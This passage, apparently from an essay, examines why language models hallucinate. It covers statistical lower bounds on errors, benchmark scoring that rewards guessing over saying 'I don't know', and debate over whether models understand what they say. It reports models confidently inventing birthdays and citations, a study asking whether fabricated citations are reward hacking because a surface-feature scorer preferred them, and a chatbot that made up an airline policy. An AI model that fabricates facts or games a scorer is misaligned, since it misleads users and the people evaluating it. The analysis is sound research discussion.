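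Mooney relies on the mistakes much more. His continuum of intelligence sounds like the reliability view, but he also takes stupid mistakes as a sign that the models' statistical patterns leave out something people grasp. That is a claim about what is inside the model, so he is closest to Moore's own view, that researchers care about representations but can test behaviour more easily. Because Mooney infers a lack of understanding from mistakes, his argument is weaker wherever the mistakes have another explanation.

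### Why a model invents a birthday

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer another explanation. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Someone who has learned to add can work out a sum they have never seen, but reading about other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out Kalai's. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never.

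The number of facts that appear exactly once is a good guide to how many are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she has never seen is then about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. The exact lower limit is

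error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements that appear once, N is the number of training examples, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. With 100 million examples, s = 0.20 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 percent.

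A model with a perfect memory could be right about everyone mentioned once, but it would still have to guess about people who never appear in its training text. The proof assumes that this text contains no false statements, so real models should do worse.

A program that answered questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and printed "I don't know" in response to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be terrible at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards.

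Kalai and colleagues distinguish such mistakes from those a model makes because it is bad at a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Counting letters does have a pattern, but models usually receive the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. That supports Mooney's expectation that better models will make fewer stupid mistakes.

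### Why the guessing continues

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

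p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 60 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 28 | 60 |
| 9 points (t = 0.9) | −260 | 60 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the research, gives real results for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

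| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), states this half of the argument in its title. An experiment in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives it some support. Naboulsi put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8 percent before post-training and 56.7 percent after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the original pretrained ones. A simple scoring program based only on surface features rated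 the post-trained answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

This shows that post-training can make one kind of invention much more common, but it doesn't show that rewards for guessing are the cause. As Naboulsi acknowledges, the models may just have learned to follow instructions, including those to supply sources. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise the rate most where invention was most tempting, but it didn't.

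### Is this Bender's explanation in other words?

Bender says language models are unreliable because they produce likely words and have no link to truth. Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining mostly restates this in mathematical terms. They say the model makes errors because training fits it to a body of text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth beyond what is in the source of the training text. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

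But the statistical account predicts which answers will be wrong. A model should do well on Einstein's birthday and badly on an obscure person's. If correct answers came "just by chance", as Bender says, we would expect no such difference. A link to the world wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake. Kalai's neighbours know what a birthday is, but they can't know his unless they learn it from someone. They would normally admit that they don't know, so we still need to explain why the model gives a date.

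The explanations do compete on this point. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) take a position close to Bender's, arguing that a transformer has no internal representation of what it knows, so better scoring cannot teach it when to withhold an answer. They also say that a transformer must always produce a continuation. This second claim is weak, because "I don't know" is a continuation too.

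Their first point is a factual claim, and there is evidence against it. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and can to some extent evaluate their own answers. The SimpleQA results suggest the same. If a model with o4-mini's accuracy had left 52 percent of the questions unanswered at random, it would have got about 12 percent of all the questions right. The newer model got 22 percent right, so the questions it left unanswered seem to be mostly ones it would have got wrong. The comparison is rough because the two models may have learned different facts.

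Ackermann and Emanuilov also report that a separate program prevented every false answer in their tests by checking each claim against a structured database and blocking the ones that failed. This is good evidence for using a checker, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to recognise some of its own bad guesses.

*What Large Language Models Know* (2024) goes further and argues that even a model's true sentences are true by accident, because the model has none of the mechanisms people use to seek or check the truth. This description is fairer to a chatbot without tools than to one that searches the web and runs programs. Even for a chatbot without tools, "accident" has the same problem as "just by chance".

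There are better reasons to doubt that new scoring rules would solve the problem. The newer model in OpenAI's example was still wrong on 26 of every 48 questions it answered. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that eliminating false answers always makes a model somewhat less useful, even if it is well calibrated. For example, a model that was 70 percent confident about every question and right 70 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. To reduce its share of wrong answers to 10 percent, it would have to stop answering altogether.

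Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which matters more to Bender. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an accurate answer about mobile phones does not count as an error under their theory, because the theory covers only the question and the answer, not what the person meant. Google's answer about the advice nurse similarly did not account for the caller's medical plan. So the statistical account can explain many false answers without settling whether the model understood the question.

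### Which mistakes count

Getting someone's birthday wrong is poor evidence that a model lacks understanding, because understanding doesn't help anyone work out a birthday. A mistake is stronger evidence when someone who understood the subject could have avoided it, as when GPT-3 answered that Maggie left her cup of juice because it was too heavy.

The same distinction limits what the mathematics proves. Das and Srivastava show that a model which produces statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce some false ones, but they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly print "4,817 + 2,356 = 7,173" without ever having seen that sum.

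Rewording a question can help distinguish a slip from a deeper failure. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides confident wrong answers into semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question corrects, and confabulations, which no rewording corrects. The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings. Confabulations were harder to fix, even when the model received outside information.

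The first kind resembles a careless expert who gets the answer right when a colleague rephrases the question. But a program that only guesses can end up in the same group by luck. If it guesses afresh each time on a question with four options, it has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If it is guessing someone's birthday, the chance is under 3 percent. So one correct answer in ten is much stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, and getting most of the ten right would be better evidence in either case.

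### Who answers for the text?

Bender has another objection to synthetic text that would hold even if the text were always correct. People are publicly committed to what they say, so if it turns out to be false, Bender says, they were either lying or misinformed. She asks who or what is accountable in this way for a machine's words.

In August 2023 the author Jane Friedman reported that books of synthetic text were on sale on Amazon under her name. She had to use her social media following to get this fixed. Even if every sentence in those books had been true, she would not have written them, and a reader with a question would have had no author to ask.

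One reply is that institutions can answer for the tools they use, and Bender's own examples support this. A "No parking" sign has no intent of its own, but it represents the intent of the people who put it up, and drivers know whom to complain to. In February 2024 Air Canada had to honour a policy on bereavement fares that its chatbot had made up, even though nobody at the airline had meant to promise it.

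Bender asks which organisation would want to be accountable for text whose content it does not control. Employers already accept something similar when they take responsibility for what their staff tell customers, and their willingness depends partly on the cost. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a year, and each false promise costs $500 to honour. The company pays $5 million a year if one answer in 100 contains a false promise, but $50,000, a small sum for a large airline, if one in 10,000 does. Accountability and reliability are different things, but a company can more easily accept accountability for a more reliable chatbot.

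The reply doesn't cover text that no organisation has put its name to, such as the books sold as Friedman's or posts by bots with no obvious operator. Compensation also can't replace every kind of commitment. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT because its community relies on people to submit what they "actually know to be accurate". Someone who checked a synthetic answer and posted it under their own name could make that commitment, but the site's volunteers couldn't keep up with the number of unverified answers.
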